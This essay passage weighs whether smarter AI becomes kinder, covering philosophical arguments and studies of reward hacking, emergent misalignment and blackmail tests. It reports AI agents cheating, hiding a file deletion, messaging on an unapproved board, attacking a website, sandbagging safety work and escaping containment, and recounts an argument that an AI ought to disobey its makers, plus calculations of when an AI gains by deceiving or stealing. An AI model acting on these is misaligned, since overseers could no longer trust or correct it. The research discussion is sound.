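MacAskill used to think that the future, if humanity survives, would achieve less than 1% of its potential value on average. He raised this to nearly 10% because of some of the arguments in the essay, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after a closer look. Most of the hope in the essay comes from bargaining. A minority who cared about the true good could trade with everyone else, perhaps leaving them the Milky Way in return for distant galaxies that few others want.

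### Natural alignment

Sekatskaya's paper, from November 2026, is more hopeful about machines. She uses "natural alignment" for the possibility that AIs will come to share our values without anyone forcing them to. This could happen if moral realism is true, among other ways. But she says that recognising a duty doesn't force anyone to carry it out, since free agents can do wrong. She also thinks that an AI that found a conflict between its makers' values and the true ones would have a duty to disobey its makers.

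Minds could also converge on the same morality even if moral realism is false. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies separately because only a limited number of shapes work well for swimming fast. Sekatskaya suggests that there may likewise be a limited number of good ways for intelligent beings to live together. For example, any social species is likely to adopt a rule against killing members of its own group, because groups without one tend to die out.

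This is a good reason to expect AIs that depend on each other to develop some rules for treating each other well, but a weaker reason to expect those rules to cover humans. Hendrycks points out that people cooperate with each other far more than with ravens, because ravens have little to offer in return. He adds that humans are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. Sekatskaya's own argument applies only while cooperation stays worthwhile for everyone involved.

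She doesn't think we can rely on natural alignment, and she expects it to fail if companies keep control of AIs by threatening to retrain or delete them. She argues that an AI won't hold on to values that people use to suppress it. She proposes giving AIs legal rights and making a social contract with them instead. Her worry makes sense for values that rest on mutual benefit, but less for values that rest on moral truth. A mind that was kind because kindness is right should stay kind to people who had done it no harm, even if its makers had treated it badly.

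### Multiplying the steps

The argument from moral truth works only if all four steps hold, so its probability is

P(all four) = P(truths exist) × P(found | exist) × P(acted on | found) × P(good for us | acted on)

where each probability assumes that all the earlier steps hold. Someone who gives every step 90% should believe the whole argument at about 66%. Someone who gives the steps 60%, 70%, 40% and 60% should believe it at about 10%, even though three of the four seem more likely than not.

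These numbers are only illustrations, and it is easy to choose them badly because people tend to judge each step separately, although the steps are linked. If Smith or Kant is right, moral truth is built into rationality, and a mind rational enough to find it would almost certainly act on it. If moral truth has nothing to do with what any mind wants, a superintelligence might still find it but would be much less likely to care. The table splits the 60% chance of moral truth between these two possibilities.

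| Kind of moral truth | It exists | AI finds it | AI acts on it | Good for us | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built into rationality | 20% | 90% | 90% | 60% | 9.7% |
| Independent of what minds want | 40% | 60% | 15% | 60% | 2.2% |

Averaged over both kinds of truth, the AI still has a 70% chance of finding moral truth and a 40% chance of being the sort of mind that would act on it. But the total rises from 10% to 12%, because the cases where an AI would find moral truth are often the cases where it would act on it. Other correlations could lower the total. For example, a truth that every rational mind must accept, whatever it is made of and whatever it needs, might contain very little about being good to humans.

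However the steps are linked, the whole argument can't be more likely to hold than its least likely step. For most people, the least likely step will probably be the claim that knowing the moral truth would make a superintelligence act on it. Philosophers are almost evenly divided on even the weak form of this claim. These totals aren't the probability that a superintelligence would be kind, since one that never discovered a moral truth could still be kind because of how engineers had trained it.

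## Would a smarter mind correct its goals or find kindness useful?

Moral truth aside, a superintelligence might have other reasons to be kind. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, examined three ways intelligence might improve conduct. An agent might be kind because kindness helps it get something else it wants. It might acquire a disposition to be kind that lasted even when kindness was no longer useful. Or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman concluded that unless people designed a highly intelligent AI to be benevolent, each of these was either unlikely to happen or not enough.

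### Kindness as a means

LessWrong's wiki article *Benevolence*, which Fox helped to edit, says that selfish people may behave well because they expect a favour in return, want a good reputation, or live among people who punish misbehaviour. The more intelligent students in the Warwick experiments seem to have cooperated for reasons like these. But such reasons disappear if other people can no longer do much to help or harm you. The article concludes that kindness is useful to an AI only while humans are roughly as powerful as it is.

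Suppose an AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. It can buy a load for a net gain of 5, or steal it for a gain of 10. If people catch and punish the AI, the theft costs it 10 instead. When the probability of punishment is *q*, stealing is worth on average

10 × (1 − *q*) − 10 × *q* = 10 − 20*q*

Buying is therefore the better choice as long as *q* is above 25%.

| Chance of punishment | Average gain from stealing | Gain from buying | The AI's choice |
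|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | Buy |
| 30% | 4 | 5 | Buy |
| 20% | 6 | 5 | Steal |
| 0% | 10 | 5 | Steal |

The AI doesn't care about people in any of these rows. As it grows stronger and harder to punish, it turns from a perfectly honest customer into a thief, though its goals stay the same. People could not have predicted the theft from its earlier honest behavior.

A stronger AI also has less to gain from people. Once it can mine zinc more cheaply than they can, it has no reason to buy zinc from them, though it may still have a use for the land they live on.

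In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), the writer Lincoln Cannon reports that Fox used people's treatment of horses as an example in a talk. The United States had more than 20 million horses in 1915 but about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars had taken over their work. The horses had little left to offer people and no way to object. Cannon replies that the animal rights movement is growing. That is true, but most people who campaign for horses do so because they care about them, so the movement is little evidence of how someone who didn't care would treat a horse.

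### Trade with a much stronger partner

The economist Henry Thompson is more hopeful in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025). He starts with an AI that people can punish, and notes that the threat of punishment works only if people lose less by punishing a theft than by putting up with it. He then supposes that people grow weaker and weaker, and argues that even an AI they can't punish could have reasons to hold back.

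If several equally strong AIs each control a territory, people can move their work away from the greediest one, so each has a reason to take less. If a single AI controls everything, people can't leave, but they will produce less if it takes all they make. Suppose taking everything yields 10 units of zinc this year and 2 in every later year, while a tax yields 6 every year. If the AI values each year's zinc at δ times the previous year's, the tax is at least as good when

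6 / (1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 2δ / (1 − δ)

which works out to δ ≥ 0.5. An AI that expected to last for centuries would probably value next year's zinc at more than half of this year's, so it would choose the tax.

Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that deals with people only once and has no stake in their future. People could respond by making just enough zinc for themselves, which would leave almost nothing to steal. If the AI wanted more, it would have to pay in advance and wait. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

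But Thompson's model also depends on people's work being worth more to the AI than the resources that keep them alive. He answers that even an AI that was better than people at everything might leave the mining to them, because its own computing power would be more valuable elsewhere. This principle, which economists call comparative advantage, explains why trade can benefit both sides, but it doesn't guarantee the weaker side a living. Horses could still pull ploughs in 1960, for example, but they cost too much to feed. Suppose one miner produces 2 tonnes of zinc a year, and simple machines could produce 3 tonnes with the land and energy that support the miner. The AI would gain by replacing the miner, even if its own computing power was more valuable elsewhere.

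Thompson also discusses an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they would pay with. He accepts that his argument covers enslavement, which would be better than extinction but not benevolent, since the AI would feed, heal and educate people only as far as this raised their output.

Nature has examples of peaceful relations between unequal parties. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* mentions gelada monkeys, which let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. It also mentions bees, which live alongside far more powerful humans to the benefit of both. However, people look after honeybees because they want honey and pollinated crops, and they treat wasps much less considerately.

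Weaker parties can also make themselves hard to attack. An abstract on AI researcher Steve Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems (2009), suggests that this could let some of them coexist with stronger ones, because setting a hard problem appears to be easier than solving it. Encryption relies on the same difference. It can protect people's messages from a stronger mind, but it can't protect physical resources such as their farmland.

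All these restraints work better on an AI that isn't sure it would win a fight. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that such an AI has less motive for conflict because fighting would risk what it gains from cooperating. If victory is worth 100 to it, defeat 0 and cooperation 30, it should attack only if its chance of winning is above 30%. A credible offer worth 80 would raise that threshold to 80%. Shulman therefore suggests building AIs whose demands people can easily satisfy. This could make the years before superintelligence much safer, but an AI that was certain to win would accept nothing less than 100.

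### Becoming trustworthy in order to be trusted

A weak AI might do better by becoming kind than by pretending. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes how this could happen. In the paper's example, an AI that wants only paperclips realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its utility function, the rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how much the AI wants it, to give the programmers' wishes as much weight as paperclips. Later it makes its code easier to read so that they can see the change is real.

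The AI makes this change for the sake of paperclips. Suppose it expects to make 1,000 tonnes if it fools the programmers, none if they catch it pretending, and 400 if it really changes. If the probability of being caught is *d*, pretending yields 1,000 × (1 − *d*) tonnes on average, so really changing is better when *d* is above 60%. Once the AI has changed, it no longer wants to betray anyone, so its kindness can continue after it becomes powerful, unlike kindness that is only a means to an end.

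The simpler incentive of keeping a good reputation may not be enough to make an agent trustworthy. Miller and colleagues point out that a single betrayal can be worth more than a reputation, especially to an agent that can rewrite itself. It could break a promise in public and then alter its goals so that future partners would trust it again. Since a ruined reputation would harm it less, other agents would have less reason to rely on its wish to keep a good one.

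An AI would probably change itself in this way only if three conditions hold: it expects to do better by its old goals, it cares how others will treat it, and those others can see at least part of its utility function. People who want to rely on this therefore need good tools for inspecting an AI's goals. Even then, the AI might have hidden something that would later restore the old goals. In the story, even the altered AI can't rule this out, and it spends a lot of computing power searching its own code.

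Miller and colleagues accept that an AI which quickly became the most powerful agent would have no reason to change its goals. At the other extreme, if thousands of equally strong AIs were fighting to survive, each would replace almost all of its original goals with whatever goals made the others treat it well. Humans would be too weak to earn the same treatment, and the pressure to survive could wear away any concern for them an AI started with.

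In a more forceful example from Häggström, a stronger AI captures the paperclip-maker, reads its code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the stronger AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain. The paperclip-maker works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it gives up wanting them. Threats from a stronger mind can therefore change an AI's goal, but only to one the stronger mind prefers. A cruel AI could use similar threats to make a kind one give up its kindness.

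These cases are exceptions to a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which says that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal in every environment. They are consistent with the weaker claim that each combination is possible in some environment.

### Questioning a goal

People who start out kind for their own advantage sometimes come to value other people's welfare for its own sake. The LessWrong article associates this shift with Kant and argues that it is unlikely in a sufficiently powerful AI, because an agent that changes its goals usually becomes less likely to achieve its current ones. For the same reason, a loving parent wouldn't take a pill that made them stop caring about their children, even if it made the parent happier.

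Häggström explains how this would work in an AI that was considering whether to replace its goal of making paperclips with one of protecting ecosystems. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard so far is the number of paperclips each would produce. Keeping the paperclip goal will nearly always lead to more paperclips, so the AI keeps it.

Fox thought that whatever goal an AI kept in this way would probably be bad for humans. According to Lincoln Cannon, Fox argued that an AI pursuing a simple goal could use up things people value, and that humans can survive in only a very narrow range of the possible arrangements of the universe's atoms. But training doesn't pick goals at random, so we can't judge how likely a bad goal is by counting the possible bad ones. The argument would be strong if engineers did choose goals randomly.

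In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the usual case for danger relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". If a superintelligence has general intelligence like ours, only more of it, they think it should be able to question its goals, since even a person brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether it was worth doing, and stop. If it has only instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at reaching whatever goal it has, they doubt that it would be dangerous. A chess program plays better than any human, but it knows nothing about the world beyond the board.

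The chess program is a poor guide to more general AI because its skill covers only one game. Companies already sell AI agents that write software and use the internet. An AI that could reach its goals in many environments would need knowledge of power stations, money and people, and it could be dangerous without ever doubting its goal.

Müller and Cannon argue more convincingly that a mind able to understand all that should also be able to reflect. They consider four ways it might fail to improve its goals. It might be unable to reflect on them, choose not to, reflect without revising them, or revise them without acting on the revision. They say all four conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the changes.

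Dung replies that understanding ethics isn't the same as caring about it. A superintelligence could probably reconsider its goals, but if it wanted only paperclips, it would expect a better goal to result in fewer of them, so it would have little reason to switch.

Anyone who gives this reply has to explain why people do change their goals. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise either. That seems strained, because people who give up a career to care for a sick relative appear to have changed something more important than how they get food. He also suggests that humans and AIs may differ because training sets an AI's goals separately from its reasoning. This second explanation is more convincing, at least for systems that engineers train to maximise a reward.

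Müller and Cannon also point out that Fox and Shulman based their general model of intelligence on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises whatever reward it receives. AIXI cannot revise what counts as a reward. An argument that starts from AIXI can't show that other kinds of mind would be equally unable to revise their goals.

Häggström faced a similar problem when the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the paperclip-maker couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never really been paperclips, but something like "paperclips until I find something better". He later admitted that this was a little circular, since it assumes that an intelligent mind can have a fixed final goal.

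### Learning morality along with everything else

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, argues that a mind would develop moral sensitivity as it became intelligent. He starts with babies, who can't check whether their senses are reliable without already relying on them. They have to begin by trusting both their senses and other people to some degree, then learn from experience when to withdraw that trust. By their second year, toddlers will try to help a stranger with a task that has gone wrong, without being promised a reward. At three or four, children resist adults' rules that they think are harmful or unfair.

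Railton says two-year-old children and chimpanzees are about equally good at solving problems alone, but the children readily work with others on a task and share the proceeds, which even adult chimpanzees don't do. He credits this difference with much of what humans later achieved, including language. He expects AIs to benefit from cooperation too. Self-driving cars, for example, would learn faster if they shared their data than if each kept its own to gain an advantage.

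He also cites research on psychopaths, who tend to be impulsive and bad at foreseeing the consequences of their actions. In the pooled studies of psychopathy, however, emotional coldness was, on average, almost unrelated to intelligence, so people can apparently lack concern for others without being much less intelligent.

When Railton's students were asked about a roommate who had pushed the man off the bridge in the trolley case, 70 to 80% said they would trust the roommate less. Railton thinks people judge an act partly by imagining what sort of person would do it, which uses the same knowledge that helps them predict each other. He may be right, but an AI, like a swindler, could predict the students' distrust without feeling any itself.

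Railton accepts that manipulative people can do well by exploiting a community that others maintain. But he doubts they could build a good one, and he concludes that humans are worth more as partners than as "peons or fodder", which a superintelligence should be able to see. This is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to know how to cooperate, but it might prefer other partners. A million copies of one AI could share everything they learned and have little use for us.

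### Vague and conflicting goals

Dung's reply is most convincing for a mind that knows exactly what it wants. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that even "maximise paperclips" is vague. It doesn't specify whether to count staples, clips too small or flimsy to hold paper, or perfect clips in a world with no paper left. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the AI would have to work out what its goal was. If it decided that only useful paperclips counted, it would have some reason to keep people around to use them.

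Petersen thinks the AI would look for the interpretation that best fits its beliefs and other goals, much as people do when they try to work out what they really want. He thinks it would also have to stay consistent over time. He borrows an example from Street, in which Hortense, like Parfit's man, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money. But she knows she will be horrified on the day and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent has to treat its future selves as partners.

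Software can copy and alter itself so easily that an AI may not sharply distinguish a future self from somebody else. Petersen expects it to consider its past too, and to treat its designers' intentions as part of its own goal. In Petersen's view, it would then take account of everyone else's goals in the same way, and so would be reasoning ethically.

The step back to the designers is the weakest. An AI could know exactly what its designers meant and still settle on another interpretation, just as many adults know what their parents hoped they would become but became something else. Petersen also notes that his argument wouldn't apply to a goal simple enough for programmers to specify exactly, such as making as many objects as possible of one precise shape and alloy. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

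Lincoln Cannon doubts that a mind with one rigid goal would count as superintelligent, since people and many existing programs balance competing goals. He asks how an AI could keep winning wars or making money after destroying everything that makes wars and money possible. He also suspects that the evolutionary pressures that made humans more benevolent would act on an AI, and that an AI that couldn't adapt wouldn't last. But he agrees with Fox that engineers should build benevolence in rather than wait for it to emerge.

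Some goals need other people, but a chess-playing AI could play against itself. An unkind superintelligence could also do permanent damage without lasting long. Cannon's point about competing goals is more important, because training rewards a system for many things at once and may leave it with conflicting goals. Dung himself says it is harder to tell what final goal a superintelligence would have if engineers trained it without reinforcement learning.

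A mind with conflicting goals has a motive to reflect on them, because it can't satisfy them all. If one of those goals is concern for people, reflection might strengthen it or remove it as an obstacle to the others. Among people who love both animals and bacon, some have resolved the conflict by giving up bacon, but most still eat it.

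## Have AI systems behaved better as they became more capable?

Nobody has built a superintelligence, but researchers can check whether more capable AI systems behave better than less capable ones. The answer depends on what they measure. Agreement with people about whom to save in a car crash mostly shows what a model knows about human values. How a model uses its points in an economic game is closer to a measure of generosity. Its behavior when it could gain by cheating is the most relevant to a superintelligence, because in that situation a system can know what people want and still do something else.

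### Agreement with people

In an online experiment called the Moral Machine, people around the world made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should kill when it couldn't save everyone. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave thousands of similar dilemmas to 75 versions of language models. The models ranged from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

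The dilemmas varied nine factors, such as the victims' ages, how many there were and whether they were crossing legally. Takemoto measured how much each factor changed a model's choices (*m*) and people's choices (*h*), then combined the gaps into one distance:

*D* = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + (*m*₂ − *h*₂)² + … + (*m*₉ − *h*₉)²]

Larger models were closer to people, with a correlation of −0.73 between size and distance. The distance shrank roughly in proportion to *S*^(−0.10), where *S* is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger is about 21% closer to people, and one about a thousand times larger is half as far away. Models that reason in writing before they answer were closer still, and the difference was greater for small models. Takemoto's fitted equation implies that reasoning cuts the distance by about 30% for a model with a billion parameters, but only about 9% for one with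 100 billion.

An earlier study, Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto's *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025), found a weaker correlation of −0.54 among open-source models. Llama models with 70 billion parameters had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 for those with 1 to 3 billion. The commercial models had a median distance of 0.9, though many of them were probably larger than the 70-billion-parameter Llamas, so size can't be the only influence.

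Takemoto mostly chose models that developers had already trained to chat and follow instructions, so the study can't show whether size would bring models closer to people without that training. Agreement with people also isn't always admirable. People in the Moral Machine tended to spare fit people over overweight people and high-status people over low-status people, and a model scores better if it does the same.

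Even perfect agreement would be evidence only that a system can make competent moral judgments, not that it is motivated to act on them. The psychopathic offenders in the Dutch hospital also judged dilemmas much as other men did.

### Generosity in games

Economists often study cooperation with a public goods game. Suppose four players have 100 points each, and each can keep the points or put them in a shared pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets 50 of them back, while the other three gain 50 each. If everyone contributes, everyone ends up with 200 points, but a player who keeps their 100 while the others contribute ends up with 250.

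Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had language models play economic games. In the public goods game, OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while its o1 model, which reasons before it answers, contributed 20%. Reasoning also made models less willing to punish players who broke the group's norms. The paper's title comes from research on people, which found that those who decided quickly gave more than those who stopped to think.

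Keeping the points is the textbook answer to a single round, so o1 may have solved the game as a puzzle. But Li and Shirado also had models play repeatedly in groups, and the groups with reasoning models cooperated less and earned less, even when only some of the players reasoned. The more intelligent students at Warwick had instead learned to cooperate when they expected to meet again.

Written reasoning brought models' choices closer to people's in Takemoto's dilemmas but made models less generous in Li and Shirado's games. If moral knowledge and generosity came from the same ability, they should have improved together. However, the games are weak evidence about current systems, because o1 dates from 2024 and developers have changed how they train models a lot since then. Keeping points from another program also doesn't harm anyone.

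### Cheating on tasks

An AI can score well on a task without achieving the task's purpose, like a cleaner who sweeps the dust under a rug. Researchers call this reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents do this in 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

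*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
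| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Several of the most capable public models rank near the top, which appears to support the view that intelligence brings decent conduct. The small differences mean little, since the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the gap between 4% and 50%.

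Other researchers have found no such pattern. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examined tests of hacking skills in which models were supposed to hack, but only within set limits. Every model sometimes tried to go beyond those limits, and more capable models didn't do so clearly more or less often. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rates over 475 runs each were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for its successor GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, differences small enough that chance could easily explain them.

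Joseph Rogero reviewed the wider research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which now works on the dangers of AI. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) calls the results mixed. The software company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's. The same was true on a benchmark called ImpossibleBench, except for Anthropic's models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. If intelligence itself controlled cheating, the direction of the trend shouldn't depend so much on the test and the developer.

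Task difficulty may explain some of the confusion, since a model has no need to cheat on tasks it can do honestly. A model that cheats on half of the tasks it can't do honestly, and on none of the others, would cheat on 20% of a test if it could do 60% of the tasks honestly. A later version that could do 98% would cheat on only 1%, even if it were just as willing to cheat. Rogero describes a benchmark in which models that behaved well on standard tasks could start cheating on harder versions. So a falling rate of cheating on a fixed set of tasks may reflect greater skill rather than better motives. A superintelligence would find most of our tasks easy, but it might set itself much harder ones.

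Models don't seem to cheat simply because they misunderstand what people want. In 2025 the testing group METR added "Please do not cheat" to a task on which a model cheated 80% of the time, and the rate didn't change. AISI saw models consider in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then go ahead. When AISI asked models afterwards, they called their actions wrong less than half the time. Some may have thought the cheating was allowed, since they often described it accurately and defended it.

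The harm from each incident matters as well as the rate of cheating. A newer model that cheats in 0.8% of runs, down from 12% for an older one, would still do more harm overall if each incident were more than fifteen times as bad. Rogero found that cheating has become more sophisticated as models have become more capable. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board during a cybersecurity test. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. This was one of the worst incidents of the year, even though OpenAI now has the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests.

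An agent's behavior can also depend on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did.

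On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone is therefore a poor guide to how a large team of the same agents will behave. People are also more likely to break a rule when they see others break it, but a company can run thousands of copies of one model, and they will all have the same weakness.

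### Safety work as a common cause

Where more capable models do behave better, the companies' safety work may be the cause. Myers and Everett credit most of the link between capability and human-like moral judgement to expensive measures such as training models on people's ratings of answers and paying testers to look for failures. They add that a highly capable model that never had safety training, or had it removed, doesn't show the same alignment with human judgement.

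A laboratory with a lot of money, staff and computing power can afford both to make its models more capable and to train them to behave:

capability ← laboratory's resources → safety training → good conduct

This is a common cause, like a good home that makes children both clever and well behaved. If it were the only link between capability and conduct, making a model more capable would not improve its conduct.

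Making a model more capable could even make it behave worse. Suppose a big laboratory spends 90 units on capability and 10 on safety, while a small one spends 9 and 1. The big laboratory's model will be both more capable and better behaved. Then a rival threatens to overtake the big laboratory, and it moves 8 units from safety to capability. Its next model is more capable but worse behaved than its last, even though a comparison between laboratories still suggests that the two traits go together. Myers and Everett mention competition as one thing that could break the link. Another is the release of open models without safety training.

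Comparing models from the same laboratory helps remove the effects of differences between laboratories, much as researchers compared brothers to remove the effects of family. OpenAI's cheaper Sol cheated about as rarely as its flagship, Astra. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated at the same rate, although Fable is the stronger model. At Google, the larger Neon cheated less than half as often as the small Hydrogen. The more capable model had almost no advantage in two of the three comparisons.

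Models from different laboratories can also behave differently when their abilities are similar. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have about the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. Yet Fable cheated five times as often in Gray Swan's scenarios, though both rates were low enough that the difference may be partly luck.

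Like comparisons of brothers, these comparisons don't control for everything that could affect both intelligence and behavior. A company may give its flagship more safety training than its cheaper models, and a newer model benefits from what the company has learned since the last one. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, but the later model was probably both more capable and better trained to behave.

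Resources alone aren't enough. Google is one of the richest companies in the world, yet its Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst rate. Laboratories also have to decide to spend money on the problem and find methods that work. AISI similarly thinks that training techniques, including those meant to align a model, strongly affected how often models cheated in its own tests.

### Changing a model's values

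The best way to separate capability from values is to change only a model's values. Researchers can't do this perfectly, but they can give copies of one model small amounts of different training and compare their behavior.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. When asked a selection of unrelated questions, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including praise for Hitler. The original model almost never gave such answers. The examples were a tiny addition to GPT-4o's training data and would not have made it much more or less intelligent.

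Rogero describes a follow-up from Anthropic in which a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback stopped this in casual chats but not in more complicated work. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. The model still learned to cheat, but it engaged in less misconduct of other kinds, perhaps because it was now following instructions when it cheated.

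Training can also improve a model's values. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. In fictional dilemmas where the model had a strong goal and could achieve it through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, it chose the unethical option 22% of the time on average. The researchers then trained copies of the model in different ways, all on text written by language models, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself.

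| Extra training | Amount of text (millions of tokens, or word fragments) | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 | about 1% |
| Good advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 | about 1% |

In the second and third rows, the AI in the examples did the right thing every time. Adding the reasons produced most of the improvement. Training on the advice in the last row worked just as well with far less text, even though the AI in those examples was only helping someone else with a decision. It also improved the model's behavior more in a separate, broader set of tests. Training on near-copies of a test can reduce a model's misbehavior on that test without changing much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which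 Anthropic had partly trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. They also found that Claude behaved worse when the AI in a dilemma had another name. They suspect that the model then stopped playing the character it had learned in safety training and fell back on what it had learned about AIs from science fiction. This fits the idea that models take on characters from human writing. It also means that a model can behave well as one character but not as another.

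These improvements survived later reinforcement learning, and the model's conduct kept improving during it. That is mildly encouraging, because Byrnes expects training for results to wear away inherited decency. But some of that reinforcement learning may have rewarded good conduct, and there was much less of it than building a superintelligence would take. The experiments also used invented dilemmas, and Anthropic was testing its own products.

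Capability does seem to have helped with one step. To prepare the advice, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to follow the constitution more closely. When they left this step out, the rate of unethical choices was 19% instead of about 1%. A model that understands ethics well can therefore be a better teacher, even of copies of itself, so greater capability can lead to better conduct. But this depends on people who want a well-behaved model and choose what Claude should teach, and the same skill would help someone write training examples for a cruel model.

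Models with similar abilities can therefore behave very differently. A few million tokens of ethical advice cut unethical choices by about 95%, and a few thousand examples of bad code turned a polite model hostile. Making a model ten times larger brought it only 21% closer to people in the Moral Machine. These measures aren't strictly comparable, but the results suggest that a model's training predicts its behavior better than its intelligence does.

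### Shelved and unreleased models

Gray Swan's ranking covers only released models, and companies don't release every model they train. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) quotes safety chief Saachi Jain as saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

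A new version of OpenAI's flagship model had apparently behaved worse, but it is missing from the public record of released models. Choosing which models to release could produce a favourable trend by itself. Suppose a company once released any model that cheated in fewer than 20% of tests, but now requires fewer than 2% because its models have become more dangerous. Its released models will then seem to behave better as they grow more capable, even if the models it trains are no better than before.

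OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved 6.1. If the newer model is at least as capable, its low cheating rate suggests that safety work can correct bad conduct quickly. However, the model could have learned to do well on the kinds of test that its predecessor failed. Gray Swan's private scenarios make this less likely, but they measure only cheating and could miss other misconduct, such as doing poor work on purpose. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, underperformed on safety research tasks.

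OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doesn't expect AI systems to behave better automatically as they become more capable. In Mowshowitz's summary of his views, *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki calls alignment the core problem of AI research and says OpenAI will hold back from making its models more powerful if it has to. He also thinks OpenAI can't solve the problem alone and that governments will have to help enforce safety standards.

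Some people with access to the strongest models are even more worried. In November, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these unreleased models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop.

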